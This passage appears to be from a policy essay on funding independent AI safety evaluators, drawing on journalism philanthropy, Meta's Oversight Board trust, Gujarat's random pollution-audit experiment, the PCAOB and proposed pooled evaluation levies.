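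Surveys have found a similar overlap between funders' interests and the journalism they pay for. In the American Press Institute's *Charting New Ground* (2016), just over half of the funders surveyed had paid for journalism in areas where they also worked on policy. In 2023, Media Impact Funders, a network of foundations, and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 129 funders and more than 400 news organisations. More than half of the funders had increased their spending on journalism over the previous five years.

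Interviews and surveys probably miss some of the influence, because foundation officers and editors are reluctant to admit that one pressured the other and the other gave in. An editor who has come to share a funder's interests over several years may sincerely report no pressure. None of this research compared similar newsrooms with and without foundation money, so it can't establish how the newsrooms' conclusions would have differed without it.

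A donor can influence an organization's work just by choosing which subject to fund, as a well-known American case shows. The public broadcaster WNET accepted $3.5 million from the foundation of the billionaire John Arnold for a series on public pensions called *Pension Peril*. Arnold was also funding efforts to cut public pensions. The journalist David Sirota reported the connection in February 2014, and WNET returned the money within days. Arnold did not need to alter a script, because a series with that subject and title would help his cause anyway.

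A donor could influence AI evaluation in the same way. Suppose one developer is very good at stopping its models from helping people make biological weapons but poor at monitoring its AI agents. A donor with shares in that developer could pay generously for tests of biological risk across the industry. Every result would be accurate, but together they would make the developer look safer than its rivals. This could happen even if the donor didn't intend it, since people tend to worry about the dangers their friends and colleagues discuss.

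Evaluators concentrate on certain dangers. METR mainly studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, a subject that matters a great deal to many of its donors. But donors' interests don't fully determine what evaluators study. Transluce gets more than a third of its revenue from developers' employees, and it has also examined how models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o behave towards people with mental health problems.

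Donors may affect conclusions as well as the choice of subject. Most foundations in the journalism studies were not the subject of the stories they paid for, but the drug companies in the Cochrane review paid for research on their own products, and the conclusions tended to favour them. A donor with a large stake in an AI developer is somewhere between the two, probably closer to the foundations if the stake is a small part of the donor's wealth and closer to the drug companies if it is most of it.

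### How the terms of a gift change the pressure

Some evaluators would solve the problem by charging for their work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as their counterparts in established industries are. An evaluator that prefers donations can still reduce pressure from donors a good deal by setting terms for accepting them. The table shows five ways for a donor to give $6 million.

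| Terms | What the donor can do after an unwelcome report | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million a year, decided each year | Stop within twelve months | The evaluator is always close to a renewal |
| $2 million a year, promised for three years | Stop after the third year | The pressure returns in the last year |
| The same promise, extended by a year every year | Refuse to extend it, which leaves two years' money | The donor must always commit years ahead |
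| All $6 million at once, to spend | Refuse to give again | The evaluator may grow too fast and then need more |
| All $6 million at once, to invest permanently | Refuse to give again | At a 4% spending rate, it provides only $240,000 a year |

The third arrangement seems underused. It costs the donor the same per year as an ordinary three-year grant, but the evaluator always has at least two years' notice. Several donors can achieve a milder version by staggering their grants. If three donors make equal three-year grants that end in different years, only a third of the evaluator's income comes up for renewal in any one year.

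A pledge protects an evaluator only if the donor can pay it. IRIN, a news service that reports on humanitarian crises, left the United Nations at the start of 2015 with a commitment of $25 million from the Jynwel Charitable Foundation, which the Malaysian financier Jho Low controlled. The partnership ended within about a year, and IRIN had to find other donors quickly. American prosecutors later charged Low over the theft of billions of dollars from a Malaysian state fund. An honest donor whose wealth is in one AI company's shares can also fail to pay if the shares collapse, so an evaluator should ask for as much as possible in cash at the start.

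Unrestricted gifts stop donors from choosing what an evaluator studies, but they also let the evaluator's managers move money away from work that annoys a developer, just as the Scott Trust was free to give up the *Observer*. A broad restriction can help prevent this if the evaluator writes it. For example, a gift could be restricted to publishing tests of the most capable models from every major developer, with the evaluator free to decide which dangers to test for.

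A cap on any one donor's share of income limits the damage when that donor leaves. If an evaluator receives S a year from everyone else and caps each donor at a proportion c, the most it can accept from one donor in a year is

c × S / (1 − c)

An evaluator with $20 million from other donors and a cap of 15% could accept at most $3.5 million from one donor. To accept a gift as large as Epoch AI's $22.7 million in a single year, it would need almost $129 million from other donors. Spreading the gift over four years would reduce this to about $32 million a year, which is still more than most evaluators can raise. A strict cap therefore suits an established evaluator much better than a new one, which may have only one or two donors willing to take a chance on it. A new evaluator could start with a cap of 50% and lower it by ten percentage points a year until it reached 10%.

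The cap should apply to the combined gifts of everyone whose wealth depends on the same developer. Transluce already adds up gifts from each developer's employees, and it could include investors and former employees by asking anyone who gives more than, say, $100,000 whether they hold a substantial stake in a developer. Some donors would refuse to answer, and the evaluator would have to decide whether it could afford to do without their gifts.

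## Trusts that the overseen company must refill

An evaluator that can't find enough donors who don't own shares in AI companies might consider taking money from the developer it evaluates, as long as the developer puts the money in a trust and can't take it back. Facebook (now Meta) set up a trust like this in 2019 to pay for its Oversight Board. The board's members are free speech and human rights experts from around the world, who hear appeals against the company's decisions about what people can post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law, but it can reject the board's broader recommendations.

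The board has to say publicly when a rich company has made a mistake, and it is funded by that company. An AI evaluator can be in the same awkward position, although the board doesn't test AI models for dangerous abilities.

### Who controls the money and the appointments

Meta gives money to the Oversight Board Trust. The trust owns a company, Oversight Board LLC, which employs the staff and signs contracts with the board's members. In *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), Facebook gave the trust responsibility for payroll, accounting and reviewing the yearly budget, and promised that the staff would be independent of Facebook. The table shows who takes the main decisions, based on the board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) and the trust deed with its latest amendments (Oversight Board, 2026).

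| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Appointing the trustees (three to six people and a trust company) | Meta |
| Adding money to the trust | Meta, which may ignore the trustees' recommendation |
| Approving the yearly budget | The LLC's managers, who are the individual trustees and the board's co-chairs |
| Choosing new board members | The board votes for candidates, and the trustees, acting as managers, appoint or reject them |
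| Removing a board member | The trustees, acting as managers, and only for a breach of the code of conduct |
| Choosing most of the cases | A committee of board members |
| Changing the trust deed | The trustees, with Meta's consent |

Individual board members have good protection. They serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in total, and nobody may remove them because of a decision about content. The trustees may not interfere in cases either.

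Meta has much more power over the trustees. It can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of any term or the first twelve months of a renewed one. An amendment in December 2025 lengthened the second period from six months to twelve. Renewed terms last three years, so Meta can dismiss a trustee during half of each one. Each trustee receives $200,000 a year from the trust, adjusted for inflation, and the chair receives $220,000.

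The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School among the current trustees. The chair, Stephen Neal, also sits on the board of the chip maker Nvidia. That hardly matters for disputes about Facebook posts, but an AI evaluator's trust deed should bar its trustees from holding such a seat, because Nvidia's sales depend on how much AI developers spend.

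Meta must also approve the trust's investment plan and any transfer of the trust's money to another trust. For tax reasons, the deed lets Meta swap the trust's assets for others of equal value, and nothing in it seems to stop Meta from offering its own shares. There is no sign that Meta has done so, but a developer with the same right could replace an overseer's cash with its own shares, which would lose value after a damaging report.

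### The payments since 2019

Meta's first payment, announced in 2019, was $130 million. It added $150 million in July 2022, according to the Oversight Board and Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for the next three years, according to a blog post from the board cited in Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

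In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and had told members it might stop paying after that. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company had committed to funding the board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed", according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. But Engadget's source said that Meta had paid only half of the 2028 instalment, which was already smaller than earlier ones.

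On 28 May the board's co-chair announced a "top-up" to secure its work through 2028 (Carozza, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). Carozza and Reuters' first story gave no figure, but MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* cites Reuters for $13 million. At $30 million a year, $13 million would last about five months. The top-up didn't change the end date, since Meta had already said in April that its commitment ran through 2028. It may have restored part of what Meta had cut.

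These sums add up to $383 million, counting the 2024 commitment as $90 million, but Meta may have paid much less. Engadget reported that the board had received more than $280 million by April 2026, which matches the 2019 and 2022 payments alone. Engadget may have left out the later instalments, or some of the $90 million may have been a promise about how quickly the board could spend money already in the trust. In the second case, the true total could be as low as $293 million.

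### The difference between irrevocable and permanent

The Oversight Board Trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back what it has given. Delaware allows trusts for non-charitable purposes to last indefinitely, as Business Law Today (2019) explained when Facebook chose this form. The deed makes the trust perpetual as far as the law allows, but the trust could still run out of money.

The deed doesn't require anyone to add money to the trust, except that Meta must cover the managers' insurance if the trust can't. The trustees may send Meta a financial report and recommend a further payment, but Meta decides whether to pay in its "sole and absolute discretion". The bylaws do commit Meta to paying upfront for at least six years. After that, Meta uses the trust's reports to assess the board's effectiveness and decide how much to give it next.

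Like the fixed-life fund described earlier, the board's trust therefore protects the overseer less as the money runs out. A developer that dislikes a report can wait until the overseer has to ask for more money, so it doesn't need to take any back.

The overseer could avoid this only by living on investment returns, and Meta never gave its board enough for that. At the 4% spending rate used earlier, the original $130 million would have produced $5.2 million a year. The full $383 million that Meta announced would have produced about $15 million a year if paid on the first day. A permanent budget of $30 million a year would need $750 million at that rate, about twice what Meta announced.

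The real gap is probably wider, because the board seems to cost more than $30 million a year. If the full $383 million pays for the nine years from 2020 to 2028, the average is about $43 million a year, not counting investment returns. A permanent fund would need more than $1 billion to support that budget. Even the lower total of $293 million averages about $33 million a year.

### Did the board go easier on Meta?

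The public record doesn't show softer criticism around the time of each funding decision, as we might expect if Meta's control over refills had made the board timid.

By July 2022 the board had made 25 binding decisions, several of which overturned Meta's own. In its best-known case, it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but told the company to reconsider making it indefinite. Meta then made its largest payment. In April 2025 the board sharply criticised Meta for ending fact-checking in the United States and loosening its rules on subjects such as immigration (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*), and Meta cut the board's funding the following year.

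In March 2026 the board warned that Community Notes, in which users add corrections to posts, "are not a proper substitute" for fact-checkers (Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”*). A month later, news outlets reported that the board's funding might end. The board kept criticising Meta after the May top-up. In October its co-chairs attacked the company for removing an account belonging to the "No Kings" protest movement and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during an election (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026).

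This sequence is weak evidence in either direction. The board may have stayed outspoken because its members are independent-minded and have other careers. It may also have had less to lose once Meta had talked of ending its funding, and a board hoping to attract other companies has a good reason to look tough. We also can't infer that Meta cut the money because of the criticism, since Meta was looking for savings to pay for AI infrastructure and was moving moderation from people to automated systems. Nick Clegg, the executive who had supported the board most vocally, had also left in 2025.

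The number of decisions isn't much help either. The board had published more than 200 by spring 2026, at a rate of about four a month since July 2022 and fewer than two a month before. But the later figure includes summary decisions, a shorter kind that the board can issue when Meta has already admitted its mistake. Recommendations grew more slowly, from 118 in July 2022 to the 326 that Meta had answered by the end of 2025, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. There were nearly five recommendations per decision up to July 2022 and little more than one per decision since. The board might have become less demanding, or it might just be taking simpler cases.

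MediaPost reports that Meta implemented about 75% of those recommendations. Engadget, citing the board, reports that Meta agreed to at least some change in response to 75%, which is a much weaker claim. The percentage also counts a clearer error message the same as a new policy on elections. In January 2025 Meta made one of its biggest changes to content policy in years, including ending fact-checking in the US, without consulting the board.

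Money has had a more visible effect on the board's capacity. The board cut jobs in 2024, when critics already thought it was too slow. The Washington Post, quoted by Social Media Today, warned that the cuts would add to its difficulties. Two years later, Platformer's sources said that staff expected another round of cuts and that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. With fewer staff and fewer referrals, a board can examine less of what the company does, even if its rulings remain independent.

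These figures can't show whether members censored themselves. The board chooses a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives, so a member worried about funding could avoid a difficult subject by voting for a different case. Nobody outside the board would know, and there is no similar board with permanent funding to compare it with. But the members had to negotiate over their future with the company they were judging, and according to Tech Brew's account of the Platformer report, it was unclear what the board would have to change to get more money.

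### Better refill terms for an AI overseer

An AI developer could fix the main defect by paying the full amount at the start. Under the earlier assumptions, $238 million would cover ten years of a budget that starts at $30 million and rises by 3% a year. Meta paid its Oversight Board more than $238 million in the first three years. The overseer would have to ask for more money only as the ten years ran out, instead of every two or three years.

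A developer might reasonably object to giving ten years of funding to an organisation that could prove incompetent. The deed could address this by sending any money left after the organisation fails to other evaluators. Meta's deed has a similar clause that sends leftover money to organisations that protect free expression. But Meta and the trustees choose those organisations together, and an AI developer should have no part in choosing the other evaluators.

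If the developer won't pay everything upfront, a contract could require it to refill the trust by a formula. For instance, the trust might have to hold the next four years' budgets every January. With a first budget of $30 million rising by 3% a year, and ignoring investment returns, the developer would pay about $126 million at the start and about $34 million the following January. If it refused to make that second payment, the overseer would still have three years of full budgets, which is long enough to sue or find other funding.

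A fixed rise of 3% might be too low if testing becomes much more expensive. Each refill could instead be the previous one plus inflation or a small percentage of the developer's spending on computing, whichever was higher. An outside accountant would have to check the computing figure, because a developer could lower it by moving some of the cost to a partner. The overseer would also need a limit on its budget, or its managers could send the developer ever larger bills.

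The formula for refilling the trust should not depend on the overseer's effectiveness. Somebody should judge whether the overseer does good work, but if the developer does so before each payment, the overseer has a reason to please the developer.

The contract should also require four years' written notice before the payments end, with full payments until the notice expires. Members of the Oversight Board had more than two and a half years' warning that their funding might stop, which is generous compared with most grants, but the warning was informal and Meta had already begun making cuts. The overseer should be free to publish the notice, so that the developer would have to explain itself while the overseer still had staff to respond.

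The Oversight Board faces the end of its funding, but it can't work for other companies unless Meta approves changes to its legal documents. Some AI companies have privately told the board that they are open to working with it, according to Engadget. Talks with Meta began in autumn 2025, and by the following spring Meta had not agreed. Meta had been more accommodating when the trust wanted to fund Appeals Centre Europe, a separate body that settled disputes in Europe and didn't advise Meta's competitors on AI. The trust welcomed that body in the Oversight Board's *Press Releases* in October 2024.

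Meta's hesitation is understandable. For five years its officials have briefed board members on the private workings of its moderation systems, and it now competes with the companies the board would like to advise. An embedded evaluator would learn far more sensitive information about a developer's models. Whether the overseer can work for other developers should be settled before the developer pays anything, while the overseer can still walk away. The deed could let the overseer work for any developer without the founder's consent, in return for strict confidentiality rules and separate teams for competing companies. Other developers could then share the cost, although a fund with several paying companies needs its own rules.

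The deed's stated purpose should be broad enough to allow this too. Meta's deed covers decisions about content on "one or more online platforms", and any American company may add money to the trust. The founders evidently imagined other social networks joining but didn't foresee that chatbots would raise many of the same questions within a few years. An AI overseer's deed could refer to advanced AI systems in general, whoever builds them.

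These contract terms only work if someone is willing to enforce them. Trustees are unlikely to sue the developer over a late payment if it can dismiss them during half the months of a renewed term. A developer that accepted a strict refill formula but kept the kind of power Meta has over trustees could miss a payment and wait for the most troublesome trustee's term to end. Someone other than the developer should therefore appoint the trustees, and the contract should name an outside enforcer, like the one suggested for Anthropic's trust, who could sue if the trustees didn't.

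## Pooled fees, with a neutral body choosing the evaluator

An overseer funded by one developer's trust has only one source of income. If several developers paid into a pooled fund that none of them controlled, the overseer could lose one payer and keep operating. The body running the fund could also choose which evaluator tests which developer, an arrangement known as neutral assignment.

Suppose four developers agree to spend $40 million a year on outside evaluations and to divide the bill according to how much each spends on computing. A developer with 35% of the group's computing spending pays $14 million. The fund's staff pick an evaluator to test that developer's next model for a fixed fee of $3 million, and the evaluator concludes the model is too dangerous to release. The developer still owes $14 million, the evaluator still gets $3 million, and the developer has no say in who tests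 the model after that one.

The term "industry-funded" doesn't specify who chooses the evaluator or who can end the scheme. A developer that pays into a pool but picks its own evaluator can keep hiring lenient ones, and a developer that can leave the pool at a month's notice can threaten all of its evaluators at once.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on neutral assignment comes from audits of factory pollution in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered the more polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom each plant chose and paid. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to act on. A plant could buy one for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), far less than the cost of taking the required samples, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

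*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules and kept the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
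| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Re-checks | No routine ones | A second team repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the re-checks |

The second team came from engineering colleges that never audited these plants. It measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit.

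Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, with 73% of all the plants just below it. The colleges found that 59% were above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The new rules cut false readings of this kind by about 80%, to roughly 5% of the total. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so more honest firms joining the trial can't explain the improvement.

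About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. For one common measure of water pollution, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network to which the four researchers belong, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for readings far above the limit.

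The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting. A few plants with extremely high readings account for part of the fall in pollution, and capping those readings reduces the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

### What the experiment can't separate

The results can't be attributed to the pooled payment alone, because it was introduced together with the random draw, the higher fee and the re-checks. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately. The reward for accuracy came a year later, and reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the reward helped, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules, so something else could have caused the rise.

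Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Central payment achieves little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor. A randomly chosen auditor who earns less than the cost of the samples will still be tempted to make up the numbers, and an auditor whose work nobody re-checks can take a bribe.

The plants didn't pay into the pool, either. The researchers raised the money, so the experiment can't show whether an industry would keep funding audits it disliked. Gujarat went further in 2015, and under its present scheme, J-PAL says, plants pay a fixed cost and software assigns auditors at random, which leaves auditors and officials no discretion. J-PAL gives no later figures on accuracy, though, and the original researchers warned that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with auditors.

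### From chimneys to AI models

A second team can re-measure the dust in a chimney and expect a similar number, but AI evaluators have no such settled methods. A second team that disagreed about a model's dangers might be right, wrong or answering a slightly different question. Re-checks would work better on narrower matters, such as whether an evaluator ran the tests it described and whether another team gets the same scores. If a fund secretly re-checked one evaluation in five, an evaluator that falsified five evaluations would have a 67% chance of having at least one of them re-checked (1 − 0.8⁵).

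Choosing evaluators at random also requires a large enough pool. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment. Only three or four AI evaluators may be able to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and one of them may have a conflict of interest. A developer could then get to know all the others, and each evaluator would expect to be assigned to that developer again soon.

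Changing evaluators too often also wastes time, because each new one has to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. An embedded evaluator would have far more to learn, so a fund might assign one for three years and then make a new draw. Being lenient would not help the evaluator win a renewal, since the developer would have no part in granting one.

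### A compulsory fee: the PCAOB

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It is a non-profit corporation that inspects the firms that audit American public companies, sets standards for their work and can fine them. The law lets it collect a fee from public companies and brokers, and a company still owes its full fee if inspectors criticise its auditor. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*, fees total $306 million in 2026, of which public companies pay $280.3 million.

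Under the PCAOB, however, companies still choose and pay their own auditors, much as the plants in Gujarat once did. The pooled money pays only for someone to check the auditors' work. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates stock markets, wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't include that requirement.

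The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and must approve its budget each year, so the PCAOB depends on politicians more than on the companies that pay for it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by 215 to 214, a large budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. *Former regulators, academics say provision to eliminate PCAOB violates Byrd Rule* (Ho, 2025) notes that the bill would also have ended the fee. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, found that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and it was removed for that reason, which was unrelated to the quality of audits. *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025), published by TXCPA, an association of Texas accountants, recounts the episode.

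In January 2026 the SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and a 52% pay cut for its chair, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026). The PCAOB's fee fell by nearly a fifth. SEC chairman Paul Atkins called oversight of the PCAOB "a crucial check" on its authority and likened the fee to a tax, in a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026).

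The PCAOB's priorities changed too. In June 2026 it proposed dropping some rules adopted two years earlier, including a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it approved a $350 million budget for 2027, about an eighth less than in 2025. The budget still needs the SEC's approval. The PCAOB also plans to concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

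Some of these savings may be sensible, and nothing suggests that the SEC was punishing a particular finding. But the regulator became smaller and less demanding even though no company refused to pay. A compulsory fee protects an overseer from individual companies, but much less from politicians who agree with those companies or dislike regulation.

A law creating an AI fund could reduce this exposure by fixing the fee formula for five years at a time and letting the fund spend what it collected without yearly approval. Politicians could still abolish the fund, but only by passing a law. This arrangement would also weaken control over a fund that wasted its money, so an outside auditor would need to publish accounts of its spending.

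### Payers with opposing interests: the Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, a research organisation in Boston, takes money from two sides that often want different answers. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers set it up in 1980 because they kept disputing each other's science on exhaust fumes. The agency pays roughly half of the institute's core budget, and makers of vehicles and engines pay the other half in proportion to their sales. The institute's first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom Richard Nixon had ordered dismissed.

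One of the institute's committees selects and oversees the research, and another, which has no part in that work, reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whether they help the regulator or the manufacturers, and it makes no policy recommendations.

Its best-known test involved a study that it had not commissioned. In 1993 Harvard researchers published the Six Cities study, which followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other differences, the study found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The Environmental Protection Agency relied heavily on this and one other study when it introduced limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups that opposed the limits demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

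Harvard turned to the institute, which chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa to examine the data in confidence. The team checked a sample of the records against the original questionnaires and death certificates, repeated the calculations and then analysed the data in many other ways. In 2000 it put the difference in death rates at 28%, compared with 26% in the original study. The link between pollution and deaths held in most of the alternative analyses, though it was stronger among people with less education.

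Vehicle makers had thus helped fund an institute that confirmed evidence against their own interests, and they kept funding it. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the study covered pollution from many industries without singling out any company's product as dangerous. An AI evaluator's report, however, would usually name one developer and might affect its next release.

The reanalysis is also a useful model for handling confidential evidence. A body with the institute's standing could examine the passages that Anthropic removed from METR's report, keep them secret and say whether they support METR's conclusions.

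Joint funding would also ease the shortage of payers. If four developers shared the cost of an evaluator equally, each would supply 25% of its income. If a government paid half, each developer would supply 12.5%, below the 15% that some auditors treat as a warning sign. But the government would then be by far the largest payer, and its interests might be much closer to the developers' than the Environmental Protection Agency's were to the vehicle makers'.

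### Three proposals for AI

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) proposes a fund to which each large AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set minimum standards for evaluators, choose and pay them, and limit how long each could work with the same developer. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference.

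*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) would give a similar job to a new federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so Congress should have the government oversee private auditors rather than rely on agencies to do the testing. But the clearinghouse would decide who may audit, and it could face the same political pressure as an agency.

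In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers pay for and the SEC oversees. In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he expects most of the money to come from industry because the body would need expensive staff and computing. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

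The proposals differ most in what a developer could do after a bad result. The table also includes the AI Safety Fund, the closest developers have come to setting up a pooled fund.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | Mainly AI companies | The fund | The companies, by no longer paying |
| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Congress, or the developers by leaving |
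| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | The body tests models itself, with federal agencies and perhaps outside auditors | Developers at first, and the government once testing is compulsory |
| AI Safety Fund | Developers and donors | Nobody, since it awards research grants | The developers and donors |

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. The fund has paid for research on model testing methods that evaluators can use. It doesn't assign evaluators to developers, and its grants don't give recipients the right to see a developer's unreleased models or internal documents.

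The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund at first, and Koivula and Tlaie cited that arrangement as a precedent. The Forum has since taken over. An association of the paying companies is a poor choice to run a fund whose evaluators will judge those companies, even if developers have never interfered with a grant. The founding deed of a larger fund should specify who takes over if the administrator closes, and should bar the paying companies from that role.

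### How much a levy of 0.05% would raise

Koivula and Tlaie estimated that their levy would cost each large company between $10 million and $50 million. These figures are out of date because spending has since grown so quickly. Fortune reported in October 2026 that four of the largest companies planned about $740 billion in capital spending for the year.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | 0.05% of it |
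|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | $110 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | Up to $205 billion | $102.5 million |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | $85 million |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | $72.5 million |
| Total | About $740 billion | $370 million |

The total is slightly more than the PCAOB's budget for 2027. At the $600,000 a person assumed earlier, it would pay for about 600 people, probably more than the whole field of specialised safety evaluation employs. The fund couldn't spend that much money well in its first year, but two years' payments would almost cover the $750 million endowment calculated earlier.

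These figures cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses and data centres that serve ordinary business customers. Koivula and Tlaie meant to count only spending on general-purpose AI. If that were half the total, the levy would raise $185 million. Companies would also have a reason to classify as much of their spending as possible under other categories.

A levy on capital spending would also collect little from some of the most important developers. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing from other companies, and rent isn't capital spending. Amazon could therefore pay the levy on a data centre where Anthropic trains its models, while Anthropic paid little. The fund could fix this by charging developers for the computing they use, whether they own or rent it. It would have to charge only the developer, not the company renting out the computers, to avoid counting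 the same computers twice.

Unlike the fixed 3% rise assumed for an endowment, a levy tied to spending would raise evaluators' income along with their workload if developers build much larger models. That income would also fall in a slump, so the fund would need a reserve of at least a year's budget.

### Payers who can leave

A voluntary pool is most fragile when it has few members. If Amazon left the fund in the table, the fund would lose 30% of its income. If the fund instead set its budget first and divided the bill among its members, as the PCAOB does, Amazon's departure would raise everyone else's payment by 42%. Alphabet's bill would go from $102.5 million to about $146 million. These increases would give the remaining members a reason to leave too.

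The developers that most need checking may also be the least likely to join. Even in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant for failing to submit an audit, around 30% of the plants submitted none in each year of the experiment. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the old rules were among those that did not submit. A developer that knew its model had a serious weakness would have a similar reason not to opt in, and the public might see only reports on its more careful rivals.

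*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes putting a developer's money and its model access into the same multi-year agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This is a good rule for a voluntary fund. A developer might cut a payment and accept losing its reputation for generosity, but breaking a published contract that also covers access would be much more conspicuous. The contract could require four years' notice, as suggested for a trust like the one that supports Meta's Oversight Board.

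Requiring developers by law to give evaluators access may be easier than requiring them to pay fees. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) explains that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers whose models could pose systemic risks should give outside evaluators free access for testing. The code does not specify who should pay the evaluators' salaries, but a pooled fund could pay them.

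Voluntary membership does have the advantage of speed. Developers could start a fund within months, whereas a compulsory fee needs a law. Hassabis would begin with voluntary testing and make it compulsory later. The danger is that developers would use the voluntary period to shape tests they knew they could pass, and that testing might never become compulsory.

### Who controls the board

Companies that can't choose their own evaluator may try to influence the people who do. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded AI body to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the investments they rated and lost much of the public's trust during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent such influence by giving public members more seats on its board than industry members. Critics worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' interests change until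 the board's attention moves away from the public. For example, an academic appointed as a public member might later join an AI company's advisory panel.

Nguyen and colleagues don't think rules about seats are enough. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but fund decisions about what counts as safe only with money from outside the industry. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. This division seems sound because a developer gains less from influencing a computer cluster than from influencing the definition of a dangerous model. But the outside money would have to come from taxes or donors, and many large donors to AI safety own shares in AI companies.

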